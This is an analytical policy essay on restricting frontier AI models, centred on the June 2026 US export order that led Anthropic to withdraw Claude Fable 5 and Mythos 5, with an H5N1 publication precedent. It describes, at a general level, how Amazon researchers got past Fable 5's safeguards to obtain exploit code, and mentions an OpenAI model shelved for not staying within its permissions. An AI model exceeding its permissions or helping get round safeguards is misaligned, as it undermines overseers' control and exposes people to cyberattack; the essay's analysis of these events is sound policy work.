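Some people oppose restriction because they think widely available models make everyone safer. Zuckerberg argues that if only one person had a superintelligence for cybersecurity, meaning an AI well beyond human ability, that person could break into almost any system. If everyone had it, people would use it to repair their systems, and break-ins would become harder than they are today. He also expects defenders to have more computing power than criminals, and so to get more out of the same model. As evidence, he cites open-source software, which many people can inspect and repair, and the AI company Hugging Face, which relied on open models to patch flaws during a security incident.

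AI Village, a group that runs public events for testing AI safeguards, says in *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026) that attackers are exploiting software flaws sooner after they are reported, and that many independent developers keep up only by using AI coding agents. Many of these developers are not US citizens, so a rule based on nationality takes the best tools from people who maintain software that Americans use.

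A model finds flaws faster than people can safely repair them, and an attacker may need only one that hasn't been repaired. The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) reports that Microsoft dealt with more than 1,200 flaws in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025. Yuval Itzchakov, of the security company A Security, says that emergency repairs now go into core systems within hours, often without full testing. Airlines, offices and banks suffered a series of outages that month, and experts suspected hurried repairs, although Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, told Congress there was no sign that the outages were related. In NDTV's *4 Major Tech Outages In A Week*, the cybersecurity writer Nicole Perlroth warns that attackers can find and exploit flaws far faster than software makers can fix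 them.

Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, accepts that AI helps attackers and that large-scale patching causes some problems, but she thinks AI is a more "valuable friend" to defenders. Figures from Josh Bressers of the security company VulnCheck give this view some support. Of about 100,000 flaws disclosed publicly in 2026, he counted 1,363 that attackers had exploited, about 1.4%. Defenders can therefore do a lot of good by fixing the right few first, but they don't always know which those are, and the count leaves out attacks nobody noticed.

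Meta itself accepts exceptions. It declined to publish the weights of its Muse Spark model earlier in 2026 because of safety concerns, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*. Chan and Ortutay (2026) note in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that the essay appeared days after a Meta model hacked another company. Zuckerberg also wants developers to give the government copies of partly trained models so that engineers can repair critical systems before the public release. This is a short form of staged access, so he and supporters of staged access disagree mainly about how long the head start should be and who should get it.

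He offers less for biology, where defenders can't install a patch. He suggests controlling the production and sale of harmful materials, which he expects to be easier than controlling knowledge, and speeding up the approval of new treatments. Both seem worth doing whether or not models are restricted. But neither would reliably stop someone who already had the materials, and even quick approval may take longer than an epidemic takes to spread.

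### Who gains power from a restriction

Zuckerberg's deeper, political objection is that restricting what individuals can use leads towards centralization. He thinks the most dangerous course is for leading developers to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he writes, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when in the wrong.

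Others worry more about governments. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* warns that limits on open models could help a government interfere with people's access to information. After the June order, the entrepreneur Martin Varsavsky wrote that any startup making frontier models was "at the mercy of the government", according to Japan Today.

Restriction can also protect a company's profits. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe says he believes many of the developers' safety concerns are genuine, but points out that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are vulnerable to cheaper rivals. Mozilla estimated in September that open-weight models were only a little over four months behind the leading closed American ones. A law against strong open-weight models would remove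 some of that competition, whatever its purpose.

*The Future is for Everyone*, a critic's reply to Zuckerberg's essay of the same title, argues that he offers a false choice between control by an elite and distribution by Meta. A country could instead regulate high-risk uses, require independent audits, or make companies pay when their products cause harm. Meta also has an interest here, since supplying personal AI to billions of people would make it very powerful.

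These alternatives are good, but someone still decides who may use the strongest models, and an audit only checks how they do it. Zuckerberg accepts that no one person, including him, should make such decisions alone. Meta is giving its independent directors the power to approve its safety criteria and to review whether each release meets them. This does limit his authority, though directors may find it hard to overrule a founder who controls the company.

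The decision rule should count concentrated power among the lost benefits, even though nobody can quantify it. How much power becomes concentrated depends on the restriction. A classifier that blocks a few topics leaves everyone with nearly the same model. A developer that withholds a whole model and uses it for its own research gains much more power, and this may not be much safer. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", in a remark that Freedom Bunker reprints. Toh (2026) similarly argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky internal uses as well as public releases.

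### A lawful and public procedure

Many critics of the June order accept that a government may block a model but object to how this government did it. Anthropic says governments should have this power under a law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". AI Village also accepts that states have a right to regulate their companies, and asks for an open process. Japan Today reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours regulation, said officials should not make such decisions "impulsively" or out of political favouritism.

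*Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* (Frazier, 2026) explains that a lawful procedure requires people to know the rules that apply to them in time to comply. It also requires officials to act only where they have clear authority and to treat like cases alike. Treating like cases alike matters for uplift as well as for fairness, because blocking one of several similar models would hardly hinder attackers.

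Amodei proposes a law modelled on aviation safety. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model only if the tests showed unacceptable risks in these four areas, and the law would include protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The testers could work for a government agency or for private bodies that the government authorizes and inspects.

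The United States had no such law in June. The Irish Times reports that a recent executive order had set up voluntary inspections of models before release but did not let the government block one.

The main difficulty is speed. Amodei himself says that Congress can take several years to act, and that AI may change beyond recognition in that time. Officials who learn of a serious danger can't wait for a new statute, but they can act quickly under an existing one. In March 2019 the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation, grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after the aircraft's second fatal crash, using powers that Congress had granted long before. A similar law for AI could let officials issue a temporary order immediately and require published reasons and an independent review within weeks.

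The comparison with aviation is imperfect. The two crashes had already killed 346 people, so the regulator did not have to estimate an unseen danger, whereas an AI regulator would often have only test results and expert opinion. A good procedure can't strengthen that evidence, and a properly authorized official can still withdraw a harmless model. But the procedure does require the official to state the evidence, which makes a mistake easier to find and reverse.

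### The H5N1 influenza papers

Scientists and officials had to weigh most of these arguments in 2011, when two research groups wanted to publish work on the H5N1 bird flu virus. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had each produced mutations that let the virus spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. The work showed that H5N1 could become a pandemic threat, which had been uncertain until then.

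The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee that advises the US government, reviewed both papers before publication. In December 2011 it recommended that the journals leave out details that would help someone misuse the work. Only selected scientists would get the full versions, according to National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance*. SEJ (2012) reports that the board feared terrorism, and also that publication would lead more laboratories to work on the viruses, making an accidental release more likely. The two journals agreed in principle to leave out the details if the government created a way to share them with scientists who needed them, according to Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*.

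In February 2012, a panel convened by the World Health Organization supported full publication, MDedge reports. The researchers provided new data and clarifications and revised their papers. In late March the board met again and reversed its advice. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. The US government accepted the advice in April, Akst reports in *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Gov’t*.

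NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) sets out the board's test, which favours unrestricted publication unless someone could directly misuse the information to create a significant, near-term risk, or unless the risks are so great that no benefit could justify them. The first exception resembles the marginal-risk view, and the second is a form of precaution because it doesn't weigh some dangers against benefits at all.

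The members all worked with this test, and they still split because they disagreed about the facts.

| Question | Majority | Minority, on Fouchier's paper |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone misuse the work soon? | No, because the mutated viruses did not seem to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air | Yes, because they seemed to spread through the air and to be as dangerous as the original |
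| Would it help public health? | Possibly, by improving the monitoring of wild viruses and preparation for a pandemic | Probably not soon, and it might distract people from more important natural mutations |

In a milder version of the concentration argument, the majority also feared that secrecy would damage international cooperation, because other countries might think the United States was withholding information that could protect them.

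The episode gives precaution some support. The December advice was easy to reverse, unlike publication, and the board used the delay to get better information. But the papers had been revised by the time the board changed its mind, so the reversal doesn't show that its first advice was wrong. The absence of a disaster since then doesn't prove that publication was safe either, because a 1 in 5,000 risk each year would very probably not have led to one in that time.

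The board also showed that officials can explain a decision about dangerous knowledge without revealing the knowledge. It met in private and heard a classified briefing, but it published its vote, its test and the minority's reasons while leaving out the mutations.

### What carries over from a paper to a model

Nobody can recall open weights or a published paper, but the developer of a closed model keeps control of it. If the H5N1 papers had allowed the same control, the board could have tried a limited release first.

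Both the majority and the minority of the board saw a critical need for a way to give sensitive findings only to people with a legitimate reason to have them, and the board urged the government to build one quickly. Staged access now does this for models, so a developer doesn't have to choose between full publication and silence, the choice that made the 2012 decision so hard.

The board's method of judging danger works poorly for models. Its members could read both manuscripts in full and ask whether the text contained enough to make a dangerous virus, but nobody can read every answer that a model might give. Frazier quotes two legal scholars, Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel, who make a related point about export controls. They say these controls suit "discrete transfers of static information" rather than systems that produce unlimited new answers on demand.

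A model also answers follow-up questions, so someone who gets stuck halfway through a published method can ask it what to try next. Deleting a few details from a paper keeps them from its readers, but a capable model may be able to work them out or help the user do so. An official who applies the board's test to a model should therefore ask what a determined user could get over weeks of conversation, not whether any single answer is "immediately enabling". The same question applies to papers published long ago, because the people who judged them safe were thinking of readers without a model's help.

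The lost benefits differ even more. Cutting the details from two papers would have affected a fairly small number of influenza researchers. Withdrawing a general-purpose model also takes it from programmers, accountants and students who have never asked it about a virus, which is more like shutting down the journal. The nearest equivalent to cutting a few details is a classifier that covers one subject.

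## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government imposed a restriction so broad that Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Less than three weeks later, one of them was available to the public again, with a new classifier in front of it. Both sides argued their case publicly, which makes the episode a useful test of the five premises. But most of the technical record comes from Anthropic, which had good reason to play down the danger because it had filed to go public and was already fighting the government in court over a Pentagon decision to label it a "supply chain risk".

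### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Officials already distrusted the company. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government had approved 111 organizations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was reportedly a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was seeking emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

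On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Accounts of 12 June differ. Officials say they spent hours asking Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic says the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and would not describe the threat. According to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), David Sacks, an administration adviser, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused officials' request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Amodei argued on the calls with officials that the bypass was narrow. Both sides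 therefore seem to agree that Anthropic passed up a chance to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, but to disagree about how much it knew when it decided.

At 5:21 p.m. a letter arrived from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model anywhere in the world without a licence. He also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

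The letter did not bar American citizens, but the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone. Checking nationality at login would not have been enough. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that other companies had built the models into their own products. A foreign employee using a sales program might have been sending requests to Fable 5 without Anthropic knowing who she was.

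Mythos 5 returned first, although it had fewer safeguards. On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list at any time and kept the controls on Fable 5. Returning Mythos 5 first makes sense if officials were worried about who could use the model, because they could name every organization on its list. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

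### An export control on a service

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell one company that it now needs a licence to export something. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department has used such letters fairly often to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers.

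He cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A 2018 statute allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation requires a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

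The letter could apply to people inside the United States because of a rule on "deemed exports". If a company releases controlled technology to a French engineer working in California on a temporary visa, the law treats this as an export to France.

This body of law fits chips well because a chip crosses a border and its new owner keeps it. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends a question to Anthropic's computers and gets an answer, but the weights stay where they are. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that using software remotely is not an export if nobody transfers the underlying technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that members thought existing law did not cover it.

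The government could reply that extensive access might give away part of the technology, because a rival can send a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this argument would succeed. Engineers can also work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreign national the finished program as a deemed export.

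Another theory is that a model's answers are the export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests that an answer containing a working attack might count as controlled technology if someone needs it to develop or use a controlled hacking tool. This theory fits the real danger more closely, but it supports a ban on dangerous answers more readily than a ban on all answers. To justify the wider ban, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block the dangerous answers.

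The order's geographic scope is also odd, because the regulation on military intelligence concerns a short list of countries, while Lutnick's order also covered Canadians and Britons. Rozenshtein still calls the legal framework plausible on its face. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers, and the government withdrew the controls a week later.

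Even a lawful order would have had the usual weaknesses of a rule based on nationality. If Anthropic had been able to follow the letter exactly, it would have cut off a security engineer at a Canadian bank while letting an American thief keep using Fable 5. A Chinese intelligence officer might have evaded the rule by borrowing an American's account. Rozenshtein adds that such a rule could lock out some researchers needed to repair the safeguards, because many people at AI companies are foreign nationals.

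### What Amazon's researchers found

Amazon has not publicly described its findings. It said only that governments often ask its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. Amazon also had conflicting interests. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, which makes it an unlikely source of a false alarm, but it also develops its own models. Sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy raised the matter during a call about something else and stressed that he was worried about every leading developer's models.

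In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic wrote that the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. It said the model had identified a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. On 30 June Anthropic added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Such code is closer to what an attacker wants than a report of a flaw, which is a routine part of security work.

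The company then compared Fable 5 with other models and reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. All eight models it tried, including the small and fairly old Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration. If this is right, Fable 5 gave an attacker essentially no help that other models couldn't provide.

Anthropic did not say how many attempts each model needed or how much guidance the testers gave. Guidance matters because finding a flaw in a large program is much harder than confirming one after someone has pointed to the right file. Still, the government can easily repeat these tests, and a false claim about eight named models would have been risky for a company negotiating with it.

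Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report and gave some support to Anthropic's account. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions ordinary defenders would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line". She is a better witness than Anthropic, although Anthropic gave her the report.

Sacks described the same finding as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". That description is hard to reconcile with the fact that Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the demonstration. He may have been referring to what the technique could lead to, or to evidence the government has not released.

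### The government's case at its strongest

The government did not need to claim that the code in Amazon's report was dangerous. Fable 5 runs on the same model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Only the safeguards kept that ability from the public. Amazon had found a way around them within two days of the release, and nobody could be sure that it worked only for harmless requests.

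Foreign military intelligence is also the kind of attacker most likely to widen such a hole, because it has skilled staff and can spend months on a problem that an amateur would soon abandon. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick named this risk in his letter. Mayer Brown thinks public information about the models' offensive abilities gives the worry a factual basis. The attacks that Anthropic blamed on a Chinese state-backed group in 2025 make the worry more credible.

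A closed model is also easy to restore. If officials thought there was even a small chance that a hostile service could get Mythos-level help through Fable 5, they could pause access for a few weeks to find out rather than risk an attack that might be impossible to undo. They had some reason to doubt that Anthropic would act without an order. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by pausing access itself.

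This case is fairly strong, but officials weakened it. Lutnick did not say which military-intelligence uses the models would make possible. Nolan reports that Semafor was told the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass, but Semafor could not establish the basis for that suspicion. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

The government had also had an earlier chance to object. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company warned officials about the launch several times and heard no objection. Dawn cited a person close to the company who said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release. Neither source is neutral. Officials could reasonably change their minds after seeing a new bypass, but they should then have been able to explain what they had learned from it.

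In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call". According to S&P Global (2026), he said it came from the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as the part of the department that makes such assessments. If the order was based on that evaluation, Anthropic's rebuttal of the Amazon report does not answer the government's whole case. But Anthropic has reported that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic's summary is accurate, CAISI's opinion of the old safeguards is hard to reconcile with an order to withdraw the model they protected.

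### The new classifier and the terms of return

To fix the problem, Anthropic trained a classifier to recognize the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks that technique more than 99% of the time, and that the few answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker would need. The figure applies only to this technique, so it doesn't measure how well Fable 5 would resist a new one. An attacker could also keep trying. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts would give about a 63% chance of at least one success.

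Anthropic said the repair would make the classifier wrongly flag more requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how many more. Fable 5 already had a wide safety margin before this change.

Anthropic can't easily claim both that the bypass gave attackers no uplift and that blocking it made people safer. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the request goes to Opus 4.8 instead, which by Anthropic's own account can find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. If the bypass gave no uplift, the repair kept almost nothing from attackers and inconvenienced many programmers. If the repair did make people safer, the technique must have been able to reach something more dangerous than the examples in the report, and the government's worry was at least partly justified.

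The company also promised to give government testers early access to powerful future models and their safeguards, assign staff to help the testers, and quickly report serious jailbreaks. It committed to providing computing power for government research, having a team watch for jailbreak reports around the clock, and working with other companies on a common scale of jailbreak severity. It acknowledged that some of this continued existing work, so it is hard to tell how much the government gained by withdrawing the models.

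Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick's brief explanation of 30 June, which cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. The word "now" implies that the risk had changed, but the only technical change Anthropic reported was to the safeguards.

### The five premises

In this dispute, officials wanted to know whether strangers could get past Fable 5's safeguards, and whether they would then get anything they couldn't get elsewhere. Nobody publicly claimed that the model contained a secret, such as the design of a weapon, and the government did not publicly ask Anthropic to remove any knowledge from it.

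Whether the premises were true depends on which dangerous capability the government meant to keep from people. It could have been the help shown in Amazon's report or all of Mythos 5's hacking ability.

| Premise | Help shown in Amazon's report | Mythos 5's full hacking ability, reached through Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The model can supply it | True, and Anthropic accepts this | Unproven; Anthropic knew of no bypass that broad |
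| 2. It could help cause national-scale harm | Very doubtful, if the flaws were minor | Plausible, and Anthropic did not deny it |
| 3. It adds to what people can already get | False, on Anthropic's tests | True, on Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 |
| 4. The restriction keeps it from attackers | False, if other models still offer it | Probably true while both models were off |
| 5. The restriction costs less than the harm it prevents | False, if there is no uplift | Depends on how likely such a bypass was |

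The dispute was over the first and third premises, and neither column fully supports the case for withdrawal. The case looks much stronger if someone combines the proof that Fable 5 could supply something, from the middle column, with the danger and uplift from the last. An administration official came close to doing this when he told Axios that other companies' models posed no comparable threat because they had not passed the level Mythos set. That may have been true of the models as a whole, but not of the help in Amazon's report, which Anthropic could get from its rivals' models.

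The best argument for withdrawing Fable 5 therefore rests on the last column and on precaution. Officials could accept that nobody had shown a route to Mythos-level help and still think the chance that one existed was high enough to justify a short pause. This seems defensible for a few days while testers tried to extend Amazon's technique, but less so with each week they failed.

The same argument does not apply to Mythos 5. Its users were vetted partners who already faced fewer safeguards, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards gave them almost nothing. A reason to withdraw Mythos 5 would have to concern the partners, such as the suspicion about the Korean firm. Even then, officials could have asked Anthropic to remove the suspect partner, as they reportedly had with a telecoms company some weeks before.

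The withdrawal did more than inconvenience programmers. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5. They could still use Opus 4.8, but some may have had to rebuild their software at a few hours' notice. The loss of trust may last longer than the disruption. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, argued that AI is now infrastructure, and that whoever controls it can shut it off.

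Anthropic could probably have taken the narrower measure of blocking almost all cybersecurity questions for two weeks while it built the new classifier, as it had done with biology questions at launch. This would have been hard on programmers, but translators, accountants and most hospital staff could have kept using the model.

### Critics who agreed on little else

People who want more regulation disliked the order almost as much as people who want less. It came days after Amodei proposed his aviation-style law for blocking dangerous models. Rozenshtein, who thinks Congress should create a proper framework if the government intends to switch models on and off, called the letter "standardless". On the other side, Dean Ball, who briefly worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, called the move "simply cartoonish". Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the security company ThreatLocker,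 told Herrera and Nolan that licensing would hold back American developers, while criminals would ignore export rules.

Some critics suspected that the export order was retaliation. The government had already blacklisted Anthropic after it refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly cited the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. Sacks denied that the order was connected to that dispute. Hegseth's remark gave the government more reason to show its evidence, though it doesn't prove that officials acted out of spite, because a hostile government can still be right about a danger.

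Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick for that evidence on 18 June. They requested the technical evaluations behind his decision and asked whether other public models had the same ability and whether the department had tested them all against one standard (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). The third premise depends on the answers to much the same questions. They also asked whether he had followed the consultation process that the 2018 statute prescribes. Kessler told the House committee in July that no other departments had conducted a review and that the law did not require one.

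Another objection concerned the standard officials seemed to be applying. Press accounts said they wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, agrees with Anthropic that this is unattainable for now, and adds that requiring it might rule out useful frontier models altogether. A workable standard would have to specify how much a bypass must unlock, and for whom, before the government acts.

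The order may also affect what companies tell officials. Kessler said developers now know that his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process for testing models before release. This may persuade some to submit their models earlier. Ben Murphy, of the Institute for Progress, fears that the order will make developers less open with the government, since a report of one bypass was enough to take a product off the market.

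## Why the public often cannot tell what a withdrawn model knew

Fable 5 returned to the public in July 2026, but people still couldn't check whether the government had been right to stop it. The model now had a new classifier, so a researcher who tried Amazon's technique would be testing a different product from the one the order covered. Outsiders know even less about a model that its developer withdraws for good or never releases.

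### Why the evidence is missing

When a model is public, anyone can test its developer's claims about it. A researcher can try to make it write an attack on payment software, then publish her method so others can repeat the test. After the model is withdrawn, people have only the records they kept and can't run new tests. Testers may need months to learn how to draw out an ability, so an early withdrawal can leave the public with only the results from when testers knew least about the model.

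A withdrawal can also shut out people with official reasons to test the model. The US National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly lost access to Mythos 5 in June while using it to look for software flaws. The source is *US spy agency loses access to key AI tool*, New York Telegraph's reprint of another outlet's summary of a New York Times report.

People who have downloaded an open-weight model can keep testing it whatever the developer does, but a developer with full control of its model can stop everyone else from examining it. Outsiders can therefore check whether a restriction was justified most easily when it has failed to cut off access to the model.

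Sometimes the best proof of a danger is itself dangerous, as a working attack on a bank would be. A vaguer description is safer but much less convincing, because "a serious flaw in widely used software" might mean a national emergency or a bug that crashes a photo editor. Proof of a software flaw usually becomes fairly safe to publish once people have installed the fix, but a recipe for a pathogen may stay dangerous for decades.

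Officials and companies withhold other evidence to protect a source or a business. Officials may know from an intercepted message that foreign spies are using a model, and publishing the message would warn the spies to change their codes. Companies keep test results from rivals and promise their customers confidentiality. The June directive gave no specific reason for the government's concern, and the GAO never disclosed which chatbot had produced which attack plan. Some of this secrecy is justified, but a source or a trade secret rarely needs protection forever, so outsiders can fairly ask when the secrecy will end.

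Even before a withdrawal, most users never see the ability in dispute. A million people could use Fable 5 at work and truthfully report that it never helped them attack anything, because its classifiers blocked such requests. Their experience is good evidence about the safeguards but hardly any evidence about the underlying model. An official who has seen the model without safeguards may honestly reach the opposite conclusion. Elicitation is meant to reveal what the underlying model can do, but ordinary users rarely get access to the version without safeguards that testers would need.

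The public then has to rely on companies and governments, which have reasons both to overstate and to understate a danger. A company that calls its model dangerous is also advertising the model's power. Metz reports in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* that Anthropic's share price rose 15% in late November 2026 amid rumours that its AI had broken a common form of encryption. But a company facing a withdrawal order wants the danger to look small, as Anthropic did in June. Officials may exaggerate a danger to justify an order they have already given, or play one down to prevent a panic.

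The NSA has a further conflict of interest because it can use a weakness in encryption for spying until someone fixes it. People have also suspected it of creating such weaknesses. In 2014 the US standards agency stopped recommending a method of generating random numbers after press reports that the NSA had deliberately weakened the method.

These motives don't prove that a particular statement is false, but they are a reason to give more weight to statements that go against the speaker's interest. For example, Anthropic gave up flattering publicity when it answered the November rumours by announcing that its discovery had no practical effect on today's security.

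### What a withdrawal reveals

A withdrawal is still some evidence that a model was dangerous, but that evidence is weaker the more often developers and governments withdraw models that are not dangerous.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 advanced models hold dangerous knowledge. Developers and governments withdraw 80% of those 300. They also withdraw some of the other 700, perhaps because of a lawsuit, a political quarrel or high running costs. The table compares what happens when they withdraw 30% of the other 700 with what happens when they withdraw 5%.

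| | 30% of other models withdrawn | 5% of other models withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models withdrawn | 240 | 240 |
| Other models withdrawn | 210 | 35 |
| Chance that a withdrawn model is dangerous | 240 in 450, or about 53% | 240 in 275, or about 87% |
| Chance that a model still available is dangerous | 60 in 550, or about 11% | 60 in 725, or about 8% |

Before hearing any news, an outsider should think there is a 30% chance that a given model is dangerous. A withdrawal raises this to 53% in the first scenario, barely above even odds, and to 87% in the second. If officials withdrew harmless models at the same rate as dangerous ones, the chance would stay at 30% after a withdrawal.

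The chance that a withdrawn model held dangerous knowledge also depends on how many models held it to begin with. If only 50 of the 1,000 models did, and officials withdrew just 5% of the rest, that chance would be about 46%.

Nobody has reliable figures for real models, partly because so few withdrawals have happened. But people who disagree about a withdrawal can use the example to find out why. Two people who agree on everything else may still reach very different conclusions if one thinks the government seldom acts without good reason and the other thinks it often acts out of spite.

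Even a figure of 87% concerns only the first premise of the case for restriction, that the model can supply something dangerous. It doesn't show whether the danger was national in scale or whether a free model could supply the same thing.

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra for a reason other than dangerous knowledge. In September 2026, according to Reuters, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving the planned October release because the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests. A model can have this fault without knowing more about hacking or weapons than the Astra model already on sale. GPT-6.1 Astra might also have had new dangerous knowledge, but the decision to shelve it is poor evidence of that.

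In November 2026, Axios reported warnings from researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI who doubted that some unreleased models could be released safely. These warnings deserve some weight, because the researchers know the models far better than outsiders do, and employees who own shares could lose money if their company stopped releasing products. But outsiders have no access to the models and can't tell how many of the researchers' colleagues disagree. The researchers also mainly feared losing control of a model, so their warnings reveal little about what it could teach a criminal.

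### The encryption warning of December 2026

In December 2026, AI companies and the US government kept one or more discoveries about encryption secret. They did not withdraw a model, but outsiders had much the same trouble working out how dangerous the withheld information was.

Encryption relies on mathematical problems that are very hard to solve without a secret key. RSA, which is widely used in banking, works because multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product is extremely slow. According to Metz, breaking the common 2048-bit version would take many trillions of years. Elliptic-curve cryptography, another common method, relies on a different problem.

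A large quantum computer, which nobody has yet built, could solve both problems quickly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has therefore approved "post-quantum" replacements. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

In November, a rumour spread that an AI company had broken RSA. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) traces part of it to Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing expert at the University of Texas. On 24 November he wrote on his blog that he had heard many rumours of a fast way to factor large numbers, though he didn't know how much to believe them. He was "virtually certain" that the AI companies had at least one major cryptographic result they hadn't published. He later struck the comment out.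 Four days afterwards an app developer repeated the rumour about RSA, and Elon Musk replied that he had heard it from a few people.

The AI companies said nothing, so people looked for clues. The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge* reports that people grew more suspicious when an organizer of a cryptography workshop at MIT renamed a session from "Understanding the Anthropic results" to "Discussion". Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the companies' silence "a clown show". Germany's cybersecurity agency looked into the claims.

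On 30 November Anthropic published four papers based on work by an unreleased version of Claude. Martin (2026) explains in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that one paper describes new ways for a quantum computer to attack the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, while the other three support the security of lattice methods. None of them breaks RSA. According to TechSpot's *Tech giants and NSA urge encryption overhaul following undisclosed AI discoveries* (2026), the new attack beats older ones only with keys much larger than those in use and is considerably slower with today's keys. Anthropic said it had less long-term confidence in the two standards but still recommended using them.

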